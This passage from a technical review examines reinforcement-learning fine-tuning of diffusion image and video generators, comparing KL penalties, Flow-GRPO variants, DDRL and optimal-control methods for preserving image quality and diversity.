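All of this concerns quality, because Fan and colleagues did not measure variety. Their settings make it unlikely that the model that maximizes the penalized reward would produce varied images. In the single-prompt runs they multiplied the reward by 10 and the penalty by 0.01, which is equivalent to a KL weight of 0.001. At that weight, a gain of 0.01 in ImageReward makes an image about 22,000 times as likely at the optimum, relative to the base model. If DPOK's models did keep some variety, the short training run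 was probably a large part of the reason.

### Choosing the weight

Jena and colleagues searched much more widely. They added the unweighted penalty to DRaFT and tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its larger successor, SDXL, on PickScore and on HPSv2. For each pairing of model and reward, they tried eight penalty coefficients from 0.1 to 50. At 32 GPU-hours per run, the full grid comes to about a thousand GPU-hours.

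No single penalty weight suited both models. SDXL produced high-quality images at a weight of 10, and weaker penalties did not improve them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. The breakdown is odd because a very strong penalty should return the base model, where the penalty is zero. This suggests unstable training more than a bad optimum. Either way, a developer can't reuse one model's penalty weight for another and has to search again.

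McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, penalized the squared difference between velocities while tuning a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a weight of 0.04. The penalty clearly preserved diversity but somewhat lowered prompt alignment and human-preference scores, and the size of both effects again depended strongly on the weight. The trade-off was similar for their own method and for the established reinforcement learning method Flow-GRPO, although theirs would have needed a lower weight to do its best. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' penalty barely raised diversity on the same base model, perhaps because its effective strength was different. McAllister and colleagues switched the penalty off in their main experiments and call the best way of retaining variation an open problem.

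### Two objections

Jena and colleagues argue that even a well-chosen weight gives a poor trade-off between reward and diversity. Their first objection is that the penalty covers every denoising step. Penalizing every step makes sense for a language model, where every token is part of the answer, but in a diffusion model only the last state is the image. Early steps determine what kind of image appears and late steps add fine detail, so a penalty meant to protect variety should be strong early and weak late.

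The exact bound penalizes late denoising steps more heavily than early ones. With the common choice $s_t^2 = \eta_t$, the weight $w_t$ is about 0.5 at the last step and about 0.01 at the first in the original thousand-step noise schedule, so the same difference between predictions adds about fifty times as much to the penalty at the last step. Dropping $w_t$, as Jena and colleagues do, removes this imbalance. But their experiments don't cleanly test an even penalty, because they computed gradients of both the reward and the penalty only through the last denoising step. The penalty therefore corrected the model directly only at the step where, by their own account, it should matter least. It affected earlier steps only because all steps share the same network.

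Their remedy, Annealed Importance Guidance, mixes the two models' predictions at generation time, with the base model dominating early steps and the tuned model dominating late ones. Other papers change which steps receive the reward. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) links treating all steps equally in reinforcement learning to reward hacking and lost diversity, and *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) selects an interval of steps to tune. The second paper agrees only partly with Jena and colleagues, because it leaves out the latest steps as well as the earliest ones, where the image is still mostly noise. It excludes the latest steps on the grounds that tuning them brings little reward and makes reward hacking worse.

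The other complaint is that the penalty resists changes the developer wants, which Jena and colleagues call reference mismatch. Suppose a base model produces a watercolour once in 1,000 images, and a developer wants only watercolours. Even if the fine-tuned model keeps every pose and background, switching to watercolours produces a KL divergence of $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. Losing half of the poses, if all were equally common, adds only $\log 2 \approx 0.7$. The same weight multiplies both numbers, so a weight large enough to preserve the poses penalises the new style about ten times as heavily as it penalises losing half of them.

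A KL penalty can also preserve the base model's mistakes. For the prompt "Four roses", Stable Diffusion 1.5 tends to draw whiskey, because Four Roses is a whiskey brand. DPOK tuned it to draw flowers, and ImageReward rose from -0.52 to 1.12, but a stronger penalty would have favoured the whiskey. Staying close to the base model is also less useful when that model is poor. In an experiment in *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning* (2024), DPOK stayed close to the true data distribution when it started from a good pretrained model, but ended up even further from the data than where it had started when the pretrained model was bad.

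### Forward and reverse KL

The penalties so far use the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$, which averages over the tuned model's images. The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p)$, averages over the base model's images. *TMPO* (2026) compares the two for a kind of image that the tuned model stops producing. As the tuned model's probability $p_i$ of producing that kind falls to zero, the corresponding term in the reverse divergence, $p_i \log(p_i/p_{0,i})$, also shrinks to zero, while the term in the forward divergence, $p_{0,i}\log(p_{0,i}/p_i)$, grows without limit.

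In the cat example, the base model produces 50% photographs, 30% drawings and 20% paintings, and tuning drives the shares of photographs and drawings towards zero.

| Photographs and drawings left | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% each | 1.48 | 2.66 |
| 0.01% each | 1.61 | 6.34 |
| 0.0001% each | 1.61 | 10.02 |

*TMPO* overstates the problem in concluding that a model can collapse to one mode "without penalty" under reverse KL. The missing modes add nothing to the KL divergence, but the surplus of paintings adds 1.61, so the penalty is small only when the KL weight is small.

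The forward KL penalty also provides a signal even for images the tuned model has stopped producing, because its gradient averages over the base model's images, about half of which are photographs.

Simply swapping one divergence for the other changes the optimum, though. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on language models, derives the new one:

$$p(x) = \frac{\beta\,p_0(x)}{c - r(x)}$$

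where $c$ is a constant, slightly above the top reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Every mode survives, but the best one can still take nearly everything, because the combined share of all the others is at most $\beta\,(1-p_0(\text{best}))/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap to the runner-up. With the cat rewards of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and $\beta = 0.02$, the formula gives 5% photographs, 6% drawings and 89% paintings. The reverse penalty leaves about 0.01% photographs at the same weight. Under forward KL the weaker modes shrink roughly in proportion to $\beta$, whereas under reverse KL they shrink exponentially in $1/\beta$.

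Direct comparisons of forward and reverse KL penalties are scarce. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) tested both on robot control. On a door-opening task, its measure of improvement was 40.0 with the forward penalty, 21.7 with the reverse penalty and -42.1 with no penalty. These figures measure success at the task, not the diversity of outputs.

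### Anchoring to data

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, built a forward penalty into DDRL, a method NVIDIA used to train its Cosmos2.5 video models. They object to the reverse penalty because it relies on the base model's predictions for videos generated by the model being tuned. As tuning proceeds, that model generates noisy videos unlike anything in the base model's training data, and the base model's predictions for them are unreliable. In one run with a large KL weight of 0.1, the measured divergence levels off midway through training, but noise textures still appear in the later videos.

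DDRL measures the divergence from data instead. To keep the reward-weighted optimum, it transforms the reward and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[-e^{-(r(x)-c)/\beta}\Big] - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p)$$

Here $c$ is again a normalizing constant. At the maximum, the ratio $p_{\text{data}}(x)/p(x)$ equals $e^{-(r(x)-c)/\beta}$, so $p(x)$ is proportional to $p_{\text{data}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. This is the usual optimum with the data distribution in place of the base model. A developer can therefore reduce the reference mismatch by choosing data in the desired style.

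The forward term can be computed without a frozen model. Adding noise to a data sample gives Gaussian steps with known means, so each step's divergence is again a squared difference, here between the predicted noise and the added noise. The sum over steps is the ordinary diffusion loss, up to weights and a constant. In each iteration, DDRL generates a group of videos, reinforces those that score above the group's average, and trains on noised data samples at the same time. *DLPO* (2024) had already used the diffusion loss to guide reinforcement learning in a text-to-speech model.

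The algorithm that Ye and colleagues ran, unlike the one in their theorem, leaves out the exponential transform and divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. Without the transform, the penalty is a plain forward KL, whose optimum is closer to the formula with $c - r(x)$ in the denominator. This may help preserve variety, since this optimum narrows more slowly as $\beta$ falls.

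The main experiments tuned Cosmos2.5 models with 2 and 14 billion parameters, and all the experiments together took about a million GPU-hours. The baselines were Flow-GRPO with a reverse KL penalty and DanceGRPO, which has no KL penalty but starts all samples for a prompt from the same noise. The table gives text-to-video results for the smaller model tuned on VideoAlign, a reward that averages visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. The vote margin is the share of comparisons a method won against DDRL minus the share it lost.

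| Model | Reward | Text alignment | Vote margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.408 | 1.69 | -22.9 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | 1.50 | -10.5 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.408 | 1.67 | -6.7 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | 1.76 | 0 |

DanceGRPO reached the highest reward but lost text alignment. Ye and colleagues set the weight of Flow-GRPO's penalty to 0.01 after a search, and at that weight the penalty stopped the reward from rising. DDRL improved all three parts of the reward.

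Voters favoured DDRL in all 24 comparisons across models, rewards and tasks. That consistency is impressive, but several margins on the larger model are only three to five points, and about 9,600 votes spread evenly over the comparisons would leave a standard error of around four points on each. The fifteen voters did not know which method had made which video, but half of them had co-written the paper and may have recognized the baselines' typical flaws. DDRL also trained on high-quality videos that the baselines never used, so the direction of the KL divergence can't be the only reason for its advantage.

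Ye and colleagues removed that last difference in an image experiment, where they tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text and used the base model's own images as DDRL's data. DDRL raised text accuracy from 0.566 to 0.823, slightly below Flow-GRPO's 0.845, but voters preferred DDRL by 22 points. Flow-GRPO tended to simplify the scene around a large, central caption, while DDRL kept the base model's style and realism. DDRL also matched the base model on PickScore (0.865) and ImageReward (1.14 against 1.13), which Ye and colleagues take as a sign of preserved diversity. But these rewards score one image at a time, so they don't measure variety across images.

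## Group-relative policy optimization of flow-matching generators

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a baseline in several of the comparisons above, adapted group-relative policy optimization from language models to flow-matching image generators. It raised the GenEval accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4o. Many later methods keep its basic design and change one part, usually to prevent reward hacking or a loss of variety.

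### Making a deterministic sampler random

Policy-gradient methods are hard to apply to a flow-matching sampler because its only randomness is the starting noise. These methods raise or lower the probability of individual denoising steps, which takes a lot of compute to calculate when the steps are not random draws. They also rely on variation between samples, which a deterministic sampler produces only through the choice of seed.

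Liu and colleagues therefore replace the deterministic equation $dx_t = v_\theta\,dt$ with a stochastic one:

$$dx_t = \Big[v_\theta(x_t,t) + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)\big)\Big]dt + \sigma_t\,dw$$

Here $dw$ is fresh Gaussian noise, $\sigma_t$ sets its strength, and time runs backwards from 1 to 0, so $dt$ is negative. The expression in the inner brackets is the network's estimate of the noise in $x_t$, because substituting $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ and $v = \epsilon - x_0$ leaves only $\epsilon$. Each step therefore follows the velocity as the deterministic sampler does, but also removes a little more of the estimated noise and adds new noise in its place.

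The extra noise removal offsets the added noise, so at every $t$ the noisy images have the same distribution as under the deterministic sampler. Liu and colleagues prove this with the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability density changes under drift and noise. The stochastic sampler is therefore needed only during training, and users can generate images from the tuned model with the ordinary deterministic sampler.

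The balance is exact only for infinitely small steps. Flow-GRPO sets $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ with $a = 0.7$. A step from $t=0.5$ to $t=0.4$, for example, should leave noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. The extra removal reduces the old noise to 0.351, and the new noise has a standard deviation of 0.221, so the total is $\sqrt{0.351^2 + 0.221^2} \approx 0.415$. The result is slightly noisier than the samples the network was trained on at $t=0.4$.

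Fewer steps make such errors worse. Flow-GRPO uses only 10 steps during training, against 40 at test time, and its training images have visible colour drift and blurred detail. This does little harm because the method only compares the images with one another. Reducing the training steps from 40 to 10 made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. At a low noise level ($a = 0.1$), the reward rose slowly because the samples varied too little. Far too much noise ruined the images, and training failed.

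### Groups, advantages and clipping

For each prompt, the model generates a group of $G$ images (24 in Flow-GRPO), and the reward model scores each one. The advantage of image $i$ is its score relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The group mean serves as the REINFORCE baseline $b$, so GRPO doesn't need a second network to predict the reward. Every denoising step that led to image $i$ receives the same advantage.

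Generating images is slow, so the training program takes several gradient steps on each batch, and the model gradually moves away from the one that generated the images. The ratio $r_{i,t} = p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)/p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$ measures how much more likely a given denoising step has become. Flow-GRPO maximizes the average, over images and steps, of

$$\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0)$$

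The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range $1\pm\varepsilon$ with the nearest limit. Making the steps of an above-average image more likely therefore raises the objective only until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$, and making the steps of a below-average image less likely raises it only until the ratio reaches $1-\varepsilon$. Clipping limits how far the model moves from its state a few updates ago, while the KL term, the per-step squared difference between velocities from the previous section, limits how far it moves from the base model. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and to 0.01 for PickScore.

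### Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained on each of three rewards with and without the penalty. The reward column below gives the score on the task itself. The other columns give scores on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts. DeQA is a model that gives higher scores to images with fewer visible distortions and artefacts.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Reward | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward |
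|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval (base 0.63) | no | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy (base 0.59) | no | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore (base 21.72) | no | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

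On GenEval and text rendering, the penalty preserved image quality and barely reduced the reward. On PickScore, quality held up with or without it, probably because PickScore and the quality measures reward similar things. Without the penalty, however, the images converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical results. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty prevents this loss of variety.

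They show the collapse in sample images but give no diversity score, so we don't know how much diversity was lost or how much of the base model's variety the penalized model kept. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* reports much less encouraging measurements, in which a KL penalty barely reduced the loss of diversity on the same base model.

Liu and colleagues also claim that a KL penalty is not equivalent in practice to stopping early, although the two lead to the same distributions under the idealized replicator equation. Their learning curves show that penalized runs take longer to train but reach the same high reward as unpenalized ones, with image quality intact. The GenEval rows support the claim for quality, since the rewards match and the DeQA scores are far apart. But each row describes only one checkpoint, and the unpenalized model may have produced better images when it first reached 0.95.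 For variety, the evidence is again only sample images.

### Dividing by a small standard deviation

The advantage formula has a side effect when all the images in a group score about the same. The table below gives the advantage of the best image in three made-up groups of four, calculated in three ways.

| Scores in the group | Standard formula | Without dividing | From win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
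| 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 1.34 | 0.30 | 1.34 |
| 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 | 1.34 | 0.015 | 1.34 |
| 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.90 | 1.73 | 0.14 | 1.34 |

The differences in the first group are twenty times those in the second, but the standard formula gives both groups the same advantages. If the gaps of 0.01 are noise in the reward model, that noise affects the generator's training as much as real differences in quality would. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage and blame it for much of the reward hacking in GRPO.

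The division also weakens the KL penalty. Maximizing $R/\sigma_R - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, where $\sigma_R$ is the group's standard deviation, is the same as maximizing $R - \beta\sigma_R\,\mathrm{KL}$. With $\beta = 0.04$, the effective KL weight is about 0.009 for the first group in the table and 0.0004 for the second. As a model's images become more alike, their scores do too, so the penalty weakens when it is most needed. If one image scores one standard deviation higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's at the optimum for a fixed $\sigma_R$ is $e^{1/\beta} = e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, times the ratio under the base model. A Flow-GRPO model that keeps its variety with this penalty is therefore probably still far from the optimum.

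Pref-GRPO replaces scores with comparisons. A vision-language model picks the better image in every pair from the group, and the reward of image $i$ is its win rate, the share of its $G-1$ comparisons that it wins. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates spread out between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is no longer tiny.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Pref-GRPO still divides by the standard deviation afterwards. If the judge ranks the images consistently, an image that leads by 0.01 wins as surely as one that leads by 0.2, so the last column of the table is the same for all three groups. Win rates do limit the influence of an outlier. In a group of eight, the size Wang and colleagues used, one image with a greatly inflated score can have an advantage of up to 2.65 under the standard formula, but a consistent ranking gives the winner at most 1.53. An image that scores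 highly because of a flaw in the reward model is likely to be such an outlier.

An ablation with FLUX.1-dev supports the use of comparisons. When Wang and colleagues trained on scores from UnifiedReward, another vision-language model, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. Converting the same scores into win rates greatly reduced the drift and slightly raised GenEval accuracy, from 67.3% to 68.1%, and the aesthetic score, from 6.31 to 6.35. Using a judge built to compare pairs raised them further, to 70.5% and 6.52. It also increased scoring time per training step from 3 to 7 seconds for groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds for groups of sixteen. These results concern quality and prompt-following, and none of the scores measures how much images vary across seeds.

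A simpler remedy is not to divide at all. He and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without a KL penalty. They measured variety as the average distance between images for the same prompt, using features from DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder. The base model scored 21.84. Tuning on GenEval reduced this to 15.60 with the division and 15.91 without it, and tuning on text rendering reduced it to 18.15 with the division and 19.37 without it. The division therefore seems to account for only a small part of the lost variety, at least without a KL penalty for it to weaken.

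### Clipping that works on one side

The clipping rule treats increases and decreases in probability symmetrically, but in flow-matching models the ratios are not symmetric around 1. Suppose an update has moved the mean of a denoising step by $d$ standard deviations of that step's noise. For images that the old model generated, the ratio then satisfies

$$\log r = d\,z - \frac{d^2}{2}, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

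The second term pulls the logarithm below zero. About 31% of the ratios exceed 1 when $d=1$, but only 2% do when $d=4$. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRPO-Guard* that high-scoring images therefore rarely reach the upper limit, so nothing stops the model from reinforcing them repeatedly, while low-scoring images reach the lower limit easily. In the Flow-GRPO run they examined, no ratio crossed the upper limit, and ratios crossed the lower limit only at the last denoising step.

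Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to the Gaussian steps of flow models, which they contrast with the discrete tokens of language models. This overstates the contrast, because for any kind of model the average of $\log r$ is minus the KL divergence between the old and new versions. The bias is probably just larger in flow models, because a noisy image has thousands of dimensions and small shifts in each can add up to a large $d$.

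GRPO-Guard corrects the ratio by adding back the missing $d^2/2$ and rescaling:

$$\log \hat r = s_t\Big(\log r + \frac{d^2}{2}\Big)$$

where $s_t$ is again the standard deviation of the noise in step $t$. The corrected values centre on zero and have a similar spread at every step, so a single clip range works for all of them. A second correction reweights the steps. In Flow-GRPO, gradients at the least noisy steps were about 20 times as large as at the noisiest, and the reweighting cut this to about 2.5 times.

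Without any KL penalty, GRPO-Guard reached a text accuracy of 0.93, against 0.94 for Flow-GRPO. Its average over three quality scores, with the base model at 1.00, was 0.99, against 0.88 for Flow-GRPO. The quality gain was smaller on GenEval, where both models scored about 0.95 but GRPO-Guard averaged 0.89 for quality and Flow-GRPO 0.84. GRPO-Guard therefore still lost about a tenth of the base model's quality. Better clipping slows down how fast a model exploits a flawed reward, but it doesn't change which images score highest under that reward.

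The evidence on variety is again visual. After tuning on PickScore, Flow-GRPO generated nearly the same face for every seed, while GRPO-Guard's faces differed. Wang and colleagues also examined an over-optimized model's predictions during denoising. In the noisiest steps, the predicted images already had a simple layout with only the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, and lacked most of the surroundings. This fits the view that early steps determine what kind of image appears, and suggests that much of the variety is lost in those steps.

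Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, argue that the ratio is the wrong quantity to limit, even after centring, because it depends on the noise $z$ that happened to enter each image. At $d = 1$, noise alone puts about 86% of ratios outside the range 0.8 to 1.2, which is a common choice in reinforcement learning. Yet the true divergence between the old and new steps is simply $D = d^2/2$, and the training program can calculate it from velocities that it already has. Flow-DPPO therefore discards an update only if two conditions hold:

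$$D > \delta \quad\text{and}\quad A_i\,(r_{i,t} - 1) > 0$$

The first condition means the model has already moved further than the threshold $\delta$ allows. The second means the update would push it further in the same direction. The method always applies updates that bring the model back, and training collapsed when Ping and colleagues removed this exception.

They tested it with GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval. The table below shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fine-tuned on that reward alone. The last column gives PickScore on ordinary prompts not used in training.

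| Method | GenEval2 | KL from base model (×10⁻³) | PickScore, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.4 | 0 | 19.99 |
| Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 2.34 | 19.33 |
| GRPO-Guard | 85.8 | 2.05 | 19.94 |
| Flow-DPPO | 78.9 | 1.16 | 20.45 |

GRPO-Guard reached the highest reward here, but Flow-DPPO stayed much closer to the base model and was the only one of the three to improve on the unrelated prompts. Its limit $\delta$ alone can't guarantee that the model stays close to the base model, because it only limits the distance from the previous model, and many small steps in the same direction can add up to a large change.

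Ping and colleagues also tried adding the usual penalty for moving away from the base model, at three strengths, while tuning the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 klein on several rewards at once. A moderate weight of 0.001 reduced early over-optimization of PickScore and HPSv2 and raised the final GenEval2 score compared with no penalty, without lowering any of the other rewards by the end of training. This is better than in Flow-GRPO, where the penalty slowed training. The penalty probably helped because PickScore and HPSv2 are easy to raise quickly, and limiting them lets the model improve more on GenEval2, which is harder. Ping and colleagues suggest that Flow-DPPO protects against distribution collapse, but closeness to the base model is only indirect evidence of variety.

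### Penalizing some images and favouring unusual ones

GARDO, from He and colleagues, keeps the KL penalty but applies it only to images whose reward looks unreliable. For each image, the training program calculates the share of other images in the batch that score lower on the training reward, then subtracts the average of the same share for two other reward models, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. A large difference means that the image ranks much higher on the training reward than on the other two, which suggests reward hacking. The penalty initially covers the 10% of images with the largest differences, and this percentage rises or falls slowly during training.

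GARDO's second change is to replace the reference model with a copy of the current one whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 gradient steps at most. This prevents the penalty from holding back a model that has improved, but the penalty no longer keeps the model close to the base model. If training reached the optimum before each of $n$ replacements, the resulting distribution would be proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{nr(x)/\beta}$, which is the ordinary optimum with a KL weight of $\beta/n$. In practice each stage is far too short to reach the optimum, but repeated replacements still weaken the constraint, so the penalty can't preserve diversity indefinitely.

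For variety, GARDO relies on a third change. It computes each image's distance $d_i$ to its nearest neighbour in the group, using DINOv3 features, and multiplies the advantage by $d_i$ if the advantage is positive. Two near-identical images then earn almost nothing however well they score, while a good image unlike the others keeps more of its advantage. Images that score below average receive no such weighting, so the model can't gain by producing strange failures. (DiverseGRPO and DRIFT, two other GRPO variants, reward variety in different ways.)

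The table shows He and colleagues' results on GenEval after 2,000 training steps. HPSv3 is a human-preference model that was not used in training. All versions except the first GRPO run omit the division by the standard deviation.

| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty, no division | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
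| GRPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without diversity weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The ordinary penalty preserved almost all of the variety here, but GenEval accuracy had reached only 0.81, so variety may have held up partly because training had progressed less. GARDO reached 0.95 with more measured variety than the base model. Its selective penalty and moving reference recovered about two-thirds of the lost variety, and its diversity weighting recovered the rest and added more.

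The last step is less convincing than it looks, for two reasons. First, the diversity score uses the same image encoder and the same kind of distance as the training weights, so it favours the method by design. Second, the weighting shrinks positive advantages overall, as well as favouring unusual images. Two images from the base model are on average only about 0.22 apart, on a scale where unrelated features are 1 apart, and nearest neighbours are closer still. If the formula is applied as written, it therefore cuts most positive advantages to less than a quarter of their size and leaves the negative ones unchanged. The model then learns mainly what to avoid, which might slow the collapse even if the weights were unrelated to variety. Multiplying all positive advantages by the same small constant would test this.

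The gain also depends on the training algorithm. He and colleagues added GARDO to DiffusionNFT, which adjusts the velocity directly and doesn't use step probabilities. The combination again reached 0.95 on GenEval, but its diversity was 14.57, a third below the base model's. This was still higher than the 11.78 for plain DiffusionNFT, and slightly higher than the 13.70 to 13.87 for DiffusionNFT with an ordinary KL penalty.

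### Comparing pairs of images

McAllister and colleagues trace Flow-GRPO's problems to the direction of its updates. When an image scores well, Flow-GRPO makes the model more likely to repeat all the random changes made to the image during generation, though only a few of them affected its score. The rest of each update is noise that averages out slowly, and meanwhile the model drifts in ways that the reward doesn't control, for example through a series of arbitrary styles. In their experiments, long Flow-GRPO runs began to produce artefacts.

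Their alternative, finite difference flow optimization, generates two images $x$ and $\hat x$ from the same starting noise, with a little fresh noise at each step so that they differ in detail but share most of their layout. It then adjusts the velocities along both paths so that the images move in the direction

$$\big(R(\hat x) - R(x)\big)\,(\hat x - x)$$

This always points from the worse image to the better one. For small differences, the reward gap is roughly $\nabla R^\top(\hat x - x)$, so moving in this direction changes the reward in proportion to $\big(\nabla R^\top(\hat x - x)\big)^2$, which can't be negative. The method therefore gets some of the benefit of a reward gradient even when the reward has no gradient, as with human votes. It assumes that changing a half-finished image changes the final image in a similar way. McAllister and colleagues support this assumption with an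 informal argument and a proof under restrictive conditions.

The method learned faster than Flow-GRPO, reached higher rewards and produced fewer artefacts. Cleaner updates should reduce accidental drift, but the objective is still the average reward, which favours a narrow set of images. With a KL penalty, the method has much the same trade-off as Flow-GRPO.

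## Optimal-control methods that sample from the reward-weighted base model

Penalizing every denoising step produces the reward-weighted base distribution only if the starting noise has almost no influence on the finished image. Many samplers don't meet this condition, and in a deterministic sampler the starting noise completely determines the image. Optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a process towards a goal, gives the size of the resulting error and a way to remove it.

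### Steering and its cost

Suppose the base sampler goes from noise at $t=1$ to an image at $t=0$ in steps of size $h$. Tuning adds a small steering term $u$ to each step:

$$x_{t-h} = x_t + h\big[b(x_t,t) + \sigma_t\,u(x_t,t)\big] + \sqrt{h}\,\sigma_t z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $b$ is the base model's own direction of travel and $\sigma_t$ is the strength of the fresh noise. Training maximizes the reward minus the squared size of the steering:

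$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0) - \frac{\beta}{2}\int_0^1 \|u(x_t,t)\|^2\,dt\Big]$$

This cost is the per-step KL penalty in another form, because the divergence between the steered and unsteered steps is $h\|u\|^2/2$.

The best steering has a known formula. Let the base model finish a noisy image $x$ many times, and call the average of $e^{r(x_0)/\beta}$ over the results $Z(x,t)$. Then

$$u^*(x,t) = \sigma_t\,\nabla_x \log Z(x,t)$$

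The optimal steering pushes each noisy image towards noisy images from which the base model is more likely to reach a high reward. Computing $Z$ for every noisy image is infeasible, so the methods estimate this gradient and differ mainly in how they do it.

### The starting-noise bias

Steering begins only after the sampler has drawn its starting noise $x_1$. For each $x_1$, the optimum reweights the images that the base model could make from that noise, and divides by $Z(x_1,1)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. Averaging over all starting noises gives

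$$p(x_0) = p_0(x_0)\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\Big[\frac{1}{Z(x_1,1)}\,\Big|\,x_0\Big]$$

The last factor should be a constant, but it is smaller for images that come from starting noises likely to lead to high reward. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) calls this the initial value function bias. In the extreme case of a noiseless sampler, $\sigma_t$ is zero, so the steering term vanishes and tuning has no effect. Language models don't have this problem because they have no starting noise.

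The cat example shows the size of the error. Suppose half of the starting noises always lead to a photograph, and the other half lead to a drawing 60% of the time and a painting 40% of the time. The base model's overall proportions are unchanged.

| Distribution | Photographs | Drawings | Paintings | Mean reward | Effective kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 2.80 |
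| Biased optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 2.77 |
| Exact target, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 2.73 |
| Exact target, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 2.93 |

Steering can't make starting noise that produces a photograph produce a painting instead, so photographs keep their 50% share and the reward barely rises. At the same mean reward of 0.88, the exact reward-weighted target is more varied than the biased optimum and closer to the base model, with a KL divergence of about 0.01 compared with 0.06. In general, no distribution with the same mean reward is closer to the base model than the reward-weighted one.

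### Learning where to start

*Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) removes the bias by also tuning the distribution of the starting noise, with its own KL penalty. At the optimum, the probability of each starting noise is reweighted in proportion to $Z(x_1,1)$, which cancels the unwanted division. In the cat example at $\beta = 0.1$, the share of starting noises that lead to photographs would fall from 50% to 18%.

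The ELEGANT algorithm has three stages. It first runs the base model from many random starting noises and trains a network to predict the reward from the noise. Next, it trains a small diffusion process whose output replaces the usual Gaussian noise, using the predicted rewards as its objective. Finally, it trains the main steering term from these new starting points, backpropagating the reward through the whole sampler. Users then have to run both processes to make an image.

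In the prediction stage, the network should in theory predict the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, but that is numerically unstable when $\beta$ is small, so Uehara and colleagues recommend predicting the average reward instead. This shortcut is correct only if rewards are equally spread out for every starting noise. Otherwise it undervalues a noise that usually gives mediocre images and occasionally gives an excellent one.

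The diversity measurements come from biological sequences. On eight-letter DNA sequences, where the reward is predicted binding strength, ELEGANT raised the reward from 0.45 to 0.98. Diversity, the average number of edits between two sequences, fell from 5.3 to 2.5. Policy-gradient training with the same KL weight of 0.005 reached the same reward with a diversity of 2.2. Without any penalty, the model produced a single sequence. On a protein task with a weight of 0.1, ELEGANT raised the reward from 0.90 to 0.98, and diversity fell only from 2.4 to 2.2.

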